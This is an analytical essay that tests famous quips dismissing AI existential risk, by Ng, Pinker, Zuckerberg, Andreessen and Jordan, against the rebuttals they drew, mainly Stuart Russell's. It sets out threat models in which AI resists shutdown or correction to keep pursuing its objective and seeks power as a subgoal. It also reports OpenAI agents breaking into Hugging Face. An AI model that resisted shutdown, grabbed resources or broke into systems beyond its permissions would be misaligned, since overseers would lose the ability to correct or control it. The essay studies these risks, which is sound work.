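# Famous dismissive quips about AI existential risk and the rebuttals they drew

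## What AI existential risk means, and how to test a joke about it for an argument

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future. Mathematicians and philosophers wrote about versions of it decades ago. From about 2014 the subject spread to newspapers, conferences and social media, where several eminent scientists answered it with jokes. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, attributed it to alpha-male psychology, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, brought up the Terminator, turbojets and house cats. Such a joke can contain a real objection or only scorn, and it is hard to tell which without knowing the original claim.

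### The claim

Most of the jokes aim at one version of the claim, in which people lose control of an AI system. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, keep this apart from a different route to disaster, in which people misuse AI to make, say, a biological weapon. The loss-of-control version goes roughly like this:

1. Machines may come to surpass people. The far end of that road is superintelligence: AI that makes better decisions than humans across nearly all domains. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a system able to improve its own intelligence might do so over and over and get there fast. Slow progress that never stops would end in the same place.
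2. People cannot fully specify what they want. Builders give an AI system an objective, which is whatever they design or train it to achieve, often in the form of a score to maximise. Any objective simple enough to write down leaves things out. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that, food included.
3. A capable system pursuing a wrong objective may resist correction, because it will fail at that objective if somebody switches it off or rewrites it.

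The third step rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give a system the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, argues in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that even without a survival instinct, a machine has reason to avoid death because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

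Some people reply that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to settle on decent goals. The orthogonality thesis holds instead that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of building AI, in which engineers make a machine that optimises a fixed objective supplied by humans. He would replace it with systems that treat human instructions as evidence about what people want and remain uncertain about what that is.

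Each of the three steps is open to doubt. Machines may never get that far, or engineers may learn to correct them as they go. The danger may also be so distant that work on it now is wasted effort, though that also depends on lead time, which is how long it takes to prepare for a problem. These are honest objections. A critic who instead adds hatred, consciousness or glowing red eyes to a claim that includes none of them, and then attacks the result, is using a straw man, a weakened version of an opponent's claim.

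### Who was warning, and who took offence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. That same year, Elon Musk warned that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted later in The Ladders), and the physicist Stephen Hawking was also warning about AI. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, answered such fears by recalling the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell reads this as calling Musk and Hawking Luddites, and replies that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, who all clearly knew computing well, had raised concerns too.

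Russell blames tribalism, an instinct to defend one's own group, for some AI researchers hearing warnings about AI risk as an attack on their field. His evidence is a report from AI100, a group of AI researchers, which said without argument that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible." He compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that there will never be a cure for cancer. Money may also have played a part. Yampolskiy (2021) recalls in *AI Risk Skepticism* that after a paper on deliberately malicious AI, senior researchers contacted its writers because they were worried about its effect on the development and funding of AI research.

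Wounded pride cannot be the whole explanation, though. In 2009, five years before Bostrom's book, a panel of the main American association of AI researchers considered the idea of a runaway "intelligence explosion" and was sceptical. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, finds it too glib to explain either side's views by self-interest. He points out that many of the worried have passed up fortunes, and that the sceptics have a stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich. He attributes the disagreement mainly to sincere differences in starting assumptions. That view is more useful because exposing a speaker's motive doesn't answer the speaker's objection.

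Russell gathered the dismissals in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on how to keep advanced AI under human control. In the sixth chapter, "The Not-So-Great Debate", a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" collects what he considers the worst of them, all from well-known AI researchers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* treats the book as important partly because Russell was a leading figure in the field telling his colleagues they were wrong, whereas Bostrom was a philosopher with strange scenarios. The reviewer enjoyed the chapter but also called it "slightly troll-ish", which is fair. In his article, Russell lists three of the remarks, including the argument that no machine will ever kill millions of people because none has so far, and says they "hardly merit refutation" without going on to refute them.

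### Ridicule and its lookalike

An appeal to ridicule presents a claim as laughable instead of giving a reason to think it false. Suppose a geologist says that the continents were once joined, and a listener asks who had a big enough saw. The listener is mocking the idea of a saw, which the geologist never mentioned, and has given no reason to doubt that the continents were joined.

Suppose an inventor unveils a perpetual-motion machine and a visitor asks why it is plugged in. This is also a joke at somebody's expense, but it contains an argument that would be just as strong without the humour. A machine that makes its own energy needs no outside supply, so the inventor has to explain why this one has one.

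Much of the public quarrel over AI is name-calling that gives no one a reason to change their mind. Yampolskiy has collected the names that critics use for the worry or for the people who have it, among them "crypto-religious", "technopanic", "nerd Apocalypse" and "AI weenies". His own preferred term for the more extreme critics, "AI Risk Deniers", which he models on climate denial, doesn't offer a reason either.

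Swoboda and colleagues observe that scepticism about AI existential risk gets plenty of media coverage but very little rigorous treatment in academic journals, so nobody has properly developed or tested the sceptics' arguments. To do this, they rewrite popular dismissals as numbered premises with a conclusion. In 2016, for example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, responded to the extinction scenario by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" They turn remarks like his into this argument: a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after people had passed several checkpoints, such as building it at all or giving it access to weapons; people could intervene at each checkpoint; therefore people can prevent the disaster.

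Laying the argument out this way shows where it might fail. Swoboda and colleagues think the late checkpoints fail because a superintelligence would foresee the attempt to switch it off. The early ones need people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it, and Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Schmidt himself had by then begun calling AI an existential risk, although he was worried about misuse.

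There is a catch in the method. Swoboda and colleagues say openly that they care little about what any particular person meant, and a generous reader can always supply an argument that the speaker never had. For judging what a named person said, a shorter test is safer:

1. Restate the remark without the joke. If no assertion about AI or about the debate is left over, the remark was ridicule.
2. Name the premise that would carry the restated remark to its conclusion, and check whether the speaker gave it or the reader had to invent it.
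3. Say what evidence would count against that premise.

This test doesn't settle whether a quip's conclusion is true. Someone who merely sneers at the worry may still be right that the danger is negligible, and a quip that contains an argument can still be wrong.

### Calculators, cars, cults and science fiction

The first item on Russell's list is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Without the joke, this is an argument from analogy, and its premise is that being superhuman at one task is relevantly like being superhuman at nearly all of them. Software that pursues an objective through the outside world in ways its owners did not intend would be evidence against that premise, because calculators don't do this. Such evidence appeared in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform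 for sharing AI models, as Cerf (2026) mentions in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. The hack was far from taking over the world, but it is enough to undermine the analogy. The calculator remark therefore contains an argument, but a poor one. Russell gives neither the speaker nor the setting, so nobody can check whether the speaker said more than this.

In July 2017, a viewer of Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook Live broadcast asked him about Elon Musk's fears of AI. Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible". *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk Trade Jabs Over AI* (Moscaritolo, 2017) quotes the line people remembered: "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars". Zuckerberg said such people were also arguing against better diagnosis for the sick, and that he did not see how they could do that in good conscience.

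This is more a put-down than a joke, but it does contain an argument, which is that if alarm slows AI down, people will die in crashes and of illnesses that AI would have prevented. It assumes that anyone who warns about a technology opposes it. Russell answers with another quip, asking whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". His quip passes the test easily, because people who look for the ways a reactor can fail usually want reactors, and that is evidence against Zuckerberg's premise. Russell also argues that the benefits depend on handling the risks, and gives Chernobyl as an example. From 1991 to 2010 the nuclear industry added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had in the years just before the accident. The example is less one-sided than he makes it, because a defender of Zuckerberg could say that much of the damage came from public fear, which was what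 Zuckerberg was complaining about.

Musk comes out of the exchange worse than either man, because he answered on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited" and gave no reason. Zuckerberg had also said in the same broadcast that "you need to be careful about how you build it", as Lui (2017) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, but Russell's quotation leaves that out. Zuckerberg has since expressed more caution. In his July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he acknowledged that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns", and in August 2026 he promised that an independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He is still at least as keen on AI as he was, which shows that a person can talk about the risks without arguing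 against the cars.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that the "AI risk cult" had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". To support this, he quoted an encyclopedia's definition of millenarianism and inserted AI into it in square brackets. Without the insult, his claim is that people worried about AI resemble members of movements that expected the world to change completely. The missing premise is that the resemblance makes them wrong.

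An essay from the Social Science Research Council points to a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* notes that this record of failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can ever look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. Survivors will find only failed predictions, however great the danger was. The choice of comparison matters too. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post *The AI Messiah*, one reader proposed comparing the AI worry with the experience of the Aztecs and the many other peoples who suddenly met an invader with better technology. By that comparison, drastic change has happened rather often.

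Andreessen made none of this argument himself. He called the worriers a cult to explain why they sound so extreme, which is a claim about their psychology. His essay makes better arguments elsewhere. He argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also asks what observation would ever prove the worriers wrong. The toaster argument misses the claim, which requires AI to have an objective but not to be alive. The demand for a test is fair, and the worriers should answer it. Instrumental convergence at least predicts something that people can look for, which is systems that obstruct their own shutdown. The writer Alan Jacobs, who sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, annotated the essay page by page and still concluded that shouting about cults did not answer the question. The insult is also easy to turn against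 Andreessen's side. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* described the backlash he stood for as "its own religion of the engineers".

Michael I. Jordan's quip is the hardest of the four to classify. He is one of the founders of modern machine learning, an emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works in Paris. In October 2026 the newspaper *Libération* asked him whether superintelligence was an absurd concept. "Not absurd," he told Cerf, "but let's say it's a science-fiction term." On its own this is a label. To be an argument, it would need the premise that what belongs to science fiction stays fiction, and engineers building superintelligence would be evidence against that. Two months earlier Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* had told the public to expect superintelligence within a few years. Jordan would no doubt call that salesmanship, and it may be, but settling the matter would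 require looking at what the machines can do, which the label does not address.

Jordan also summarised the view of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns of extinction, as a chain of claims that science has worked out how the brain functions, that engineers can copy it in silicon, and that many copies pooling what they learn would improve exponentially. He said no step was credible. To make that an argument, he would have had to explain what was wrong with each step, and he did not do so in the interview. He was merely rude about the young employees who resign from AI companies in protest, calling them naive and hungry for attention.

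Jordan's other argument is a testable claim with no joke in it. He said that talk of superintelligence does no harm as an occasional topic, but that once it becomes the dominant discourse it is "very, very harmful" to technological development, to young people and to the mindset of whole countries. Swoboda and colleagues examined a related claim, that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now, and found little support for it, since interest in present harms had held steady or grown alongside the talk. They did not study the morale of young people, so Jordan could still be right about that. But even if the talk does all the damage he fears, the danger could still be real.

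## Andrew Ng: worrying about overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 a reporter for the website Fusion asked him about the fears of people like Musk and Hawking. Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". The interview is now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Siegel (2015) listed it on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February.

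Ng then explained the joke. He said people may colonise Mars, and hundreds of years from now overpopulation and pollution might be killing them there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He didn't know whether an AI that turns evil might come in hundreds of years or in thousands, but he said it was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

A year later, Ng used a shorter version. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, as reported by Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes a 2015 wording that already mentions "a race of killer robots in the far future". The shorter version leaves out his estimate of hundreds or thousands of years and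 his admission that he did not know how to work on the problem. Ng qualified the remark that same day, granting that robots might eventually be intelligent enough to worry about. He had no objection to committees studying the question as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

The phrase "killer robots" also caused a mix-up. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) describes an open letter in which 116 technology figures urged the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, then quotes Ng as someone less concerned. But Ng's estimate of hundreds of years was not about weapons that people build on purpose. The version that Blumenthal and colleagues quote does add a reason that other versions only imply: "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out."

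### The argument inside the joke

Taken together, the versions contain a complete argument for leaving the problem alone:

1. Dangerous AI is hundreds of years away.
2. Nobody can do useful work on it now.
3. There will be enough time to do the work later.

Ng supplied all three himself, so the full remark easily passes the test for an argument. The one-liner barely passes, because someone who hears only that has to guess why the worry is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The second premise is also stronger than the famous first one. If no work done today could help, it is pointless however near the danger is, whereas distance alone doesn't make the work pointless.

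When the interviewer asked whether 40 more years of progress might produce a sentient machine, Ng said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". As evidence that it was far off, he pointed to translation programs, which had read far more matching English and Chinese text than any person could in a lifetime but still translated much worse. The interviewer complained that this did not answer the question. In an undated interview for Stanford University's *Stanford’s Robot Makers*, Ng again put general intelligence hundreds or thousands of years away and said that nobody saw a clear way to get there.

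Ng also said in 2015 that he saw no "realistic path" from current software to software that turns evil, and that most people he talked to did not think AI was on the way to consciousness. Like Andreessen's toaster, this mostly misses the worry. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong at the time, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one reader objected that "AIs don't turn evil," and another said the danger was programming that departs from the programmers' values. Ng's claim is relevant only if it means that current methods will never produce a machine capable enough to be dangerous, in which case it is more support for the first premise.

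### The asteroid and the move to Mars

Russell answers the point about distance by comparing the risk to an asteroid. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argues, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start on a solution. They would begin an emergency project at once, because nobody could say in advance how much time it needed. When to start therefore depends on how long a solution might take as well as on how far off the danger is.

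Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is 300 years off and that learning to control it takes 50 years. Ng is then right, because people can wait two centuries with time to spare, and they will do the work better once they know what the machines look like.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that it arrives in 30 years. The average forecast only falls from 300 years to 273, but waiting is now risky. If it does arrive in 30 years, people who start today get 30 of the 50 years they need, and people who wait two decades get 10. Starting now is worth the money if 0.1 × *u* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost of the early work, *L* is the cost of the disaster and *u* is the chance that the early work would prevent it. Even if *u* is only one in a hundred, starting now is worth it if the disaster would cost more than a thousand times as much as the research.

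Ng had said that he didn't know whether it would be hundreds of years or thousands. Somebody that unsure has little basis for ruling out 30 years. According to one LessWrong reader's summary, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then the best-known group working on the problem, took a similar view. It was not confident that superintelligence would come soon, but thought that uncertainty should stop people from assuming they had enough time.

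Russell's other reply is that the analogy is false. He thinks the joke works because nobody expects to move billions of people to Mars, whereas the world is already spending huge resources on more capable AI. He suggests a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival, which he says some might call "unwise".

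Russell's reply is also a quip, and it contains an argument, though it is a little unfair to the original. Ng had assumed in the interview that people would colonise Mars, so he was not relying on the trip never happening. Russell changed the problem the settlers would face from overcrowding, which builds up over generations and can be seen coming, to a lack of air, which would kill the first people to arrive.

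Whether Ng's third premise holds depends on which of the two a loss of control would resemble. Nielsen grants that fixing problems as they appear has worked for thousands of inventions, and defenders of that approach can point to the treaty that dealt with the ozone hole. But the approach works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and experts can badly misjudge that. Admiral William Leahy, for example, told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

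### Whether anyone could have done useful work

Russell's asteroid is an easier case than AI in one respect. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know roughly how to make it miss, by pushing it early enough. In 2015 nobody could describe the dangerous machine, let alone say how to make it safe. That is Ng's second premise, and Russell's analogy doesn't answer it. In the formula above, if *u* is zero, no disaster is large enough to justify starting early. One LessWrong reader conceded that Ng's remark seemed accurate for the ordinary meaning of "productive", and asked only whether unproductive work might be worthwhile anyway.

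Ng's premise was that nobody could yet work productively on the problem, but some productive work was possible within about two years of the interview. In 2017 Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better. The method lets a machine learn an objective that nobody can write down, and the difficulty of writing down objectives was part of the original worry. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

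Ng has since relied on results of this kind himself. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, given to a US Senate forum in December 2023, he argued that AI was unlikely to go rogue partly because it was "already very good at avoiding accidental harms". He took the point from an article by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on model alignment, which means training a system to behave as its makers intend. That reassurance is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody could have worked usefully on preventing such harms.

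It is much less clear how much the early work helped with superintelligence. Nielsen argues that a good deal of alignment research speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities, and the training method that made chatbots pleasant also made them easier to sell. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. The second premise was therefore too pessimistic about what researchers could find to do, though it may have been right that they would not get far.

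### How far off it looks now

Ng's premise that the danger is distant has held up worst. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would amount to superintelligence. Less than three months earlier, the boldest of them had given only even odds of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

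Their main evidence is a report by METR, an independent evaluator that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. From October 2025, the company's models gained about 29 points a year on an index of tests, up from about 15. METR estimates this as a 1.9-fold speed-up, and guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI helping to build AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one.

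There are good reasons not to rely on the exact year. METR's speed-up could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. The public version of the report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and METR calls the 80% a guess. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. Their most aggressive model later put the chance of the speed-up they now believe in below 4%.

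Other people disagree with the whole picture. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. Ng made a similar argument in 2015, using translation as his example. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea of extinction by 2030. But he could be right and machines could still be dangerous in 2040, and we can't tell from a list of missing innovations how many years they will take.

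The new forecasts would have to be wrong by an enormous margin for Ng's figure to hold. Even if the superhuman researcher took fifty times as long as Lifland and colleagues expect, it would still arrive this century. Newport may be right that something essential is missing, but nobody can now be confident that it will stay missing for hundreds of years. Without that confidence, waiting is the gamble described above.

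### Ng's case since 2023

Ng no longer relies on the argument that the danger is far off. When prominent researchers and executives signed a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, he replied on Twitter that he saw no "meaningful risk", according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. That October he accused large technology companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with freely available models. Musk replied that the danger lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage", according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

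His Senate statement contains the most careful version of his view. Ng considered the next 100 years, a period in which his 2015 estimate would have had almost nothing happening, and multiplied three probabilities:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

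The product is 1 in 10 million. To his credit, Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, since the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Assigning 10% to each step gives 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher. The steps may also not be independent, since a system able to obtain such weapons is probably better at hiding from the others. Still, an opponent can dispute the calculation step by step, unlike the joke in the same statement that he could no more disprove extinction by AI than prove that our radio signals won't bring hostile aliens. He also asked Congress to fund agencies to work through such scenarios, whereas in 2016 he had not even wanted to sit on the committee.

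On Bloomberg TV in September 2026, Ng called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, traces the latest wave of alarm to an Anthropic researcher's resignation post and reports finding people imitating one another rather than the campaign Ng described. Jordan also called the warnings science fiction a month later. Neither that label nor Ng's accusation shows that the danger is small.

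Ng has also changed his mind about which problems deserve attention instead. In 2015 he was more worried about jobs, and in 2016 he suggested a basic income or paying people to study. On 22 October 2026 he called mass job losses unlikely, as IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026) reports. That month he gave fake intimate images made without people's consent as an example of a neglected harm.

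He gave that example on an Economist podcast, where he said AI poses no significant existential risk. The Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026) reports that he was asked there about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He called it an engineering problem to fix, and compared AI to commercial aviation, which became safer as people found and corrected faults. This is his old third premise without the timescale of centuries, and the break-in partly supports him, because people discovered it and could investigate. But aviation had decades of crashes to learn from, and investigators were still alive after each one to study the wreckage. Ng would need to show that people will also survive the first serious loss of control over AI.

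## Steven Pinker: alpha males, the Y2K bug and killer gerbils

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made his best-known remarks about AI risk in 2015, when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) called the fear of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy" and said it was closer to "the Y2K bug than the Manhattan Project". He wrote that visions of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that many "techno-prophets" never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate innocents.

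That last remark describes the worriers and gives no reason to think them wrong, but the essay also offers four reasons. A machine's goals are separate from its intelligence, so an intelligent machine need not have power as a goal. The human urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which machines have not been through. Engineers will build in safeguards, with the same common sense they applied to table saws and food processors. And AI improves so slowly that people will have plenty of time to correct mistakes.

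### A premise that both sides share

People who worry about AI risk also believe the first of these. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker wrote, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes the same distinction. Russell and Pinker both trace it to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and Pinker has called "orthogonality thesis" a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence.

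The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible "in principle". A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Bostrom does not say that all goals are equally likely or that machines will tend towards bad ones. Russell thinks engineers who work within the standard model take the thesis for granted, because algorithms that learn by maximising a reward will accept any reward.

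The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejects it, saying that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell answers that the machine may understand those problems and still have no reason to avoid them if its objective leaves them out.

Pinker takes the shared premise to mean that a machine will lust for power only if somebody builds that in, which nobody sensible would do. People worried about AI take it to mean that decency also has to be built in, and they don't think anybody knows how to do that reliably. Both inferences are reasonable, but Pinker's covers only final goals. Russell replies that the machine will develop the dangerous drives anyway, as subgoals of "any objective" and "regardless of its gender", an argument known as instrumental convergence.

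Suppose a machine has no rivals, no hormones, and only one objective, which is to grow as much wheat as possible. More land means more wheat, so it has a reason to acquire land and to stop anyone from taking it back. Pinker is probably right about where human dominance comes from, but that rules out only one way for a machine to end up seeking power. Russell overstates his side a little when he says "any objective", since a machine told to shut itself down at noon has no reason to keep itself running after that.

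### The Y2K bug and the culture of safety

The Y2K bug was a fault in programs that stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Some people expected disaster, but very little happened when 2000 arrived. Even the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who takes AI risk seriously, treats it as a scare that outsiders were right to dismiss.

But programmers had spent years before 2000 repairing the faulty code, which by common estimates cost hundreds of billions of dollars. People still argue about how much of this work was necessary, because some countries that did far less also had little trouble. If the repairs prevented serious failures, Pinker's comparison supports the people worried about AI, since they would be the ones calling for repairs. If the repairs were mostly wasted, the comparison supports him, though Y2K had a known date and a known remedy and AI has neither.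 Either way, Y2K is hard to reconcile with his faith in engineers' common sense, because competent programmers had used two-digit years on purpose, to save memory, and left them in place for decades.

Pinker developed the point about engineers in a 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits a "culture of safety", in which governments and engineers study accidents and change designs accordingly. He complains that prophets of AI disaster write as if none of this had happened and engineers would suddenly hand the physical world over to untested machines.

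Russell answers that such a culture works only because people point out ways a design could fail and then prevent them. This is a strong reply because it makes the people Pinker scolds part of the culture he admires. However, Russell also says Pinker considers it inappropriate to call attention to the risks of AI at all. Pinker's essay is milder. He accuses worried people of underestimating norms and institutions, but doesn't object to looking for faults. His statistics have the same weakness as Ng's comparison with aviation, because both involve accidents that people survived and could learn from.

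His claim about the speed of AI progress has aged worst. In 2015 he called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and said human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". He also doubted that anyone would ever have enough economic reason to duplicate the whole human mind. Companies now compete openly to build superintelligence, and some forecasters expect it within a few years.

### Pinker and Russell argue it out

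The two men met on a podcast in June 2020, transcribed in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). Pinker rejected as fallacious the argument that a machine must survive to achieve its goals. He said his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet. He added that a honeybee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony, not itself.

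The iPhone is no better an example than the calculator, because it doesn't make plans. The bee is a good example, and it shows that a system with goals need not put its own survival first. But Russell never said otherwise. He treats survival only as a means to other goals. A bee with nothing to sting still avoids spiders, because it has to stay alive to collect nectar. Pinker was attacking a straw man, the claim that an intelligent system must preserve itself "at all costs", although Russell's phrase "any objective" encouraged that reading.

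Pinker also attacked the idea that an intelligent machine will inevitably want to dominate. Russell called this another straw man and said he knew of no serious thinker in the field who believed it. Pinker had some excuse, because people worried about AI often compare humanity's future to the fate of the dodo or of peoples conquered by Europeans, and Russell himself brings up chimpanzees. But those comparisons are about power, and people have ruined the habitats of many animals without wishing to dominate them. Two years later, when he had less excuse, Pinker was still warning against the assumption that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

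Pinker and Russell spent longest on machines with a single goal. Pinker had called these scenarios "self-refuting" in his 2019 essay because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine clever enough to rewire brains but too dim to understand an instruction. He told Russell that even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine.

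Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. Suppose a machine has *n* goals and scores each possible future as

*w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

where *g* is how well that future meets a goal and *w* is how much the goal counts. Each future gets one total, so the machine has one ranking of futures, just as it would with one goal. Anything missing from the list counts for zero, and the machine will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere. Russell's example was the colour of the sky. Nobody puts it on a list of human values, but many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes.

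Pinker answered that the scare stories all involve a single goal anyway. He said the machine that gives people tumours in order to cure cancer came from Russell's own book. He was right, so the charge of inventing a weak opponent fails for this example. But Russell had used the machine to illustrate a flaw that remains when engineers add more goals, and Pinker kept returning to the illustration.

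Pinker also said that a machine pursuing one goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent". This contradicts his own best argument, made in 2015, that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If they are, a narrow goal cannot make a machine stupid. He is more convincing when he says that interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence. Today's chatbots are good at that, which makes a machine that takes instructions too literally less likely than it seemed in 2014. But a machine could still understand what people want and be trained to pursue something else.

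Pinker's remaining safeguard was to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control. Russell pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the circuit. (The famous Pentium bug was in division, but his point holds.) Testing a superhuman machine would be far harder, because the tests would have to cover its possible effects on the world as well as its internal workings.

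Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for people to foresee what the machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everybody flawlessly. That is a good objection to the idea of an all-knowing machine, and Russell agreed that some scenarios feared in the field were physically impossible. But a dangerous machine would only have to plan better than the people trying to stop it.

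Russell's weakest example was the fossil fuel industry, which he offered as proof that the concern is real. He took the idea from the inventor Danny Hillis and said the industry behaves like a profit-maximising algorithm that has outwitted the human race. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Facebook was a better example, because it had spread a click-based objective around the world before dropping it as the wrong one.

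Russell also conceded that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make AI safe or restrict its development. The two men's forecasts were therefore fairly similar in 2020, though Pinker expected ordinary engineering to prevent disaster and Russell was relying on the kind of warning that Pinker found overwrought.

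### Killer gerbils and the worry budget

The expected harm of a disaster is its probability *p* multiplied by the harm *L* it would do. Some people reason that extinction would prevent so many future lives that *L* is practically infinite, which makes *p* × *L* enormous however small *p* is. Pinker objected that this reasoning applies to any disaster that is not logically impossible. He asked whether people should therefore also be working to stop "toxic killer gerbils" from evolving and nibbling the human race to death.

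This is the best of Pinker's jokes because its absurdity shows that a rule that makes gerbils as urgent as AI cannot tell anyone what to work on. Russell replied by asking whether Pinker would want to question the plan if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed billions of toxic gerbils. Russell's joke is just as good, and it gives a reason to think that *p* is not tiny, which the arithmetic with infinities leaves out.

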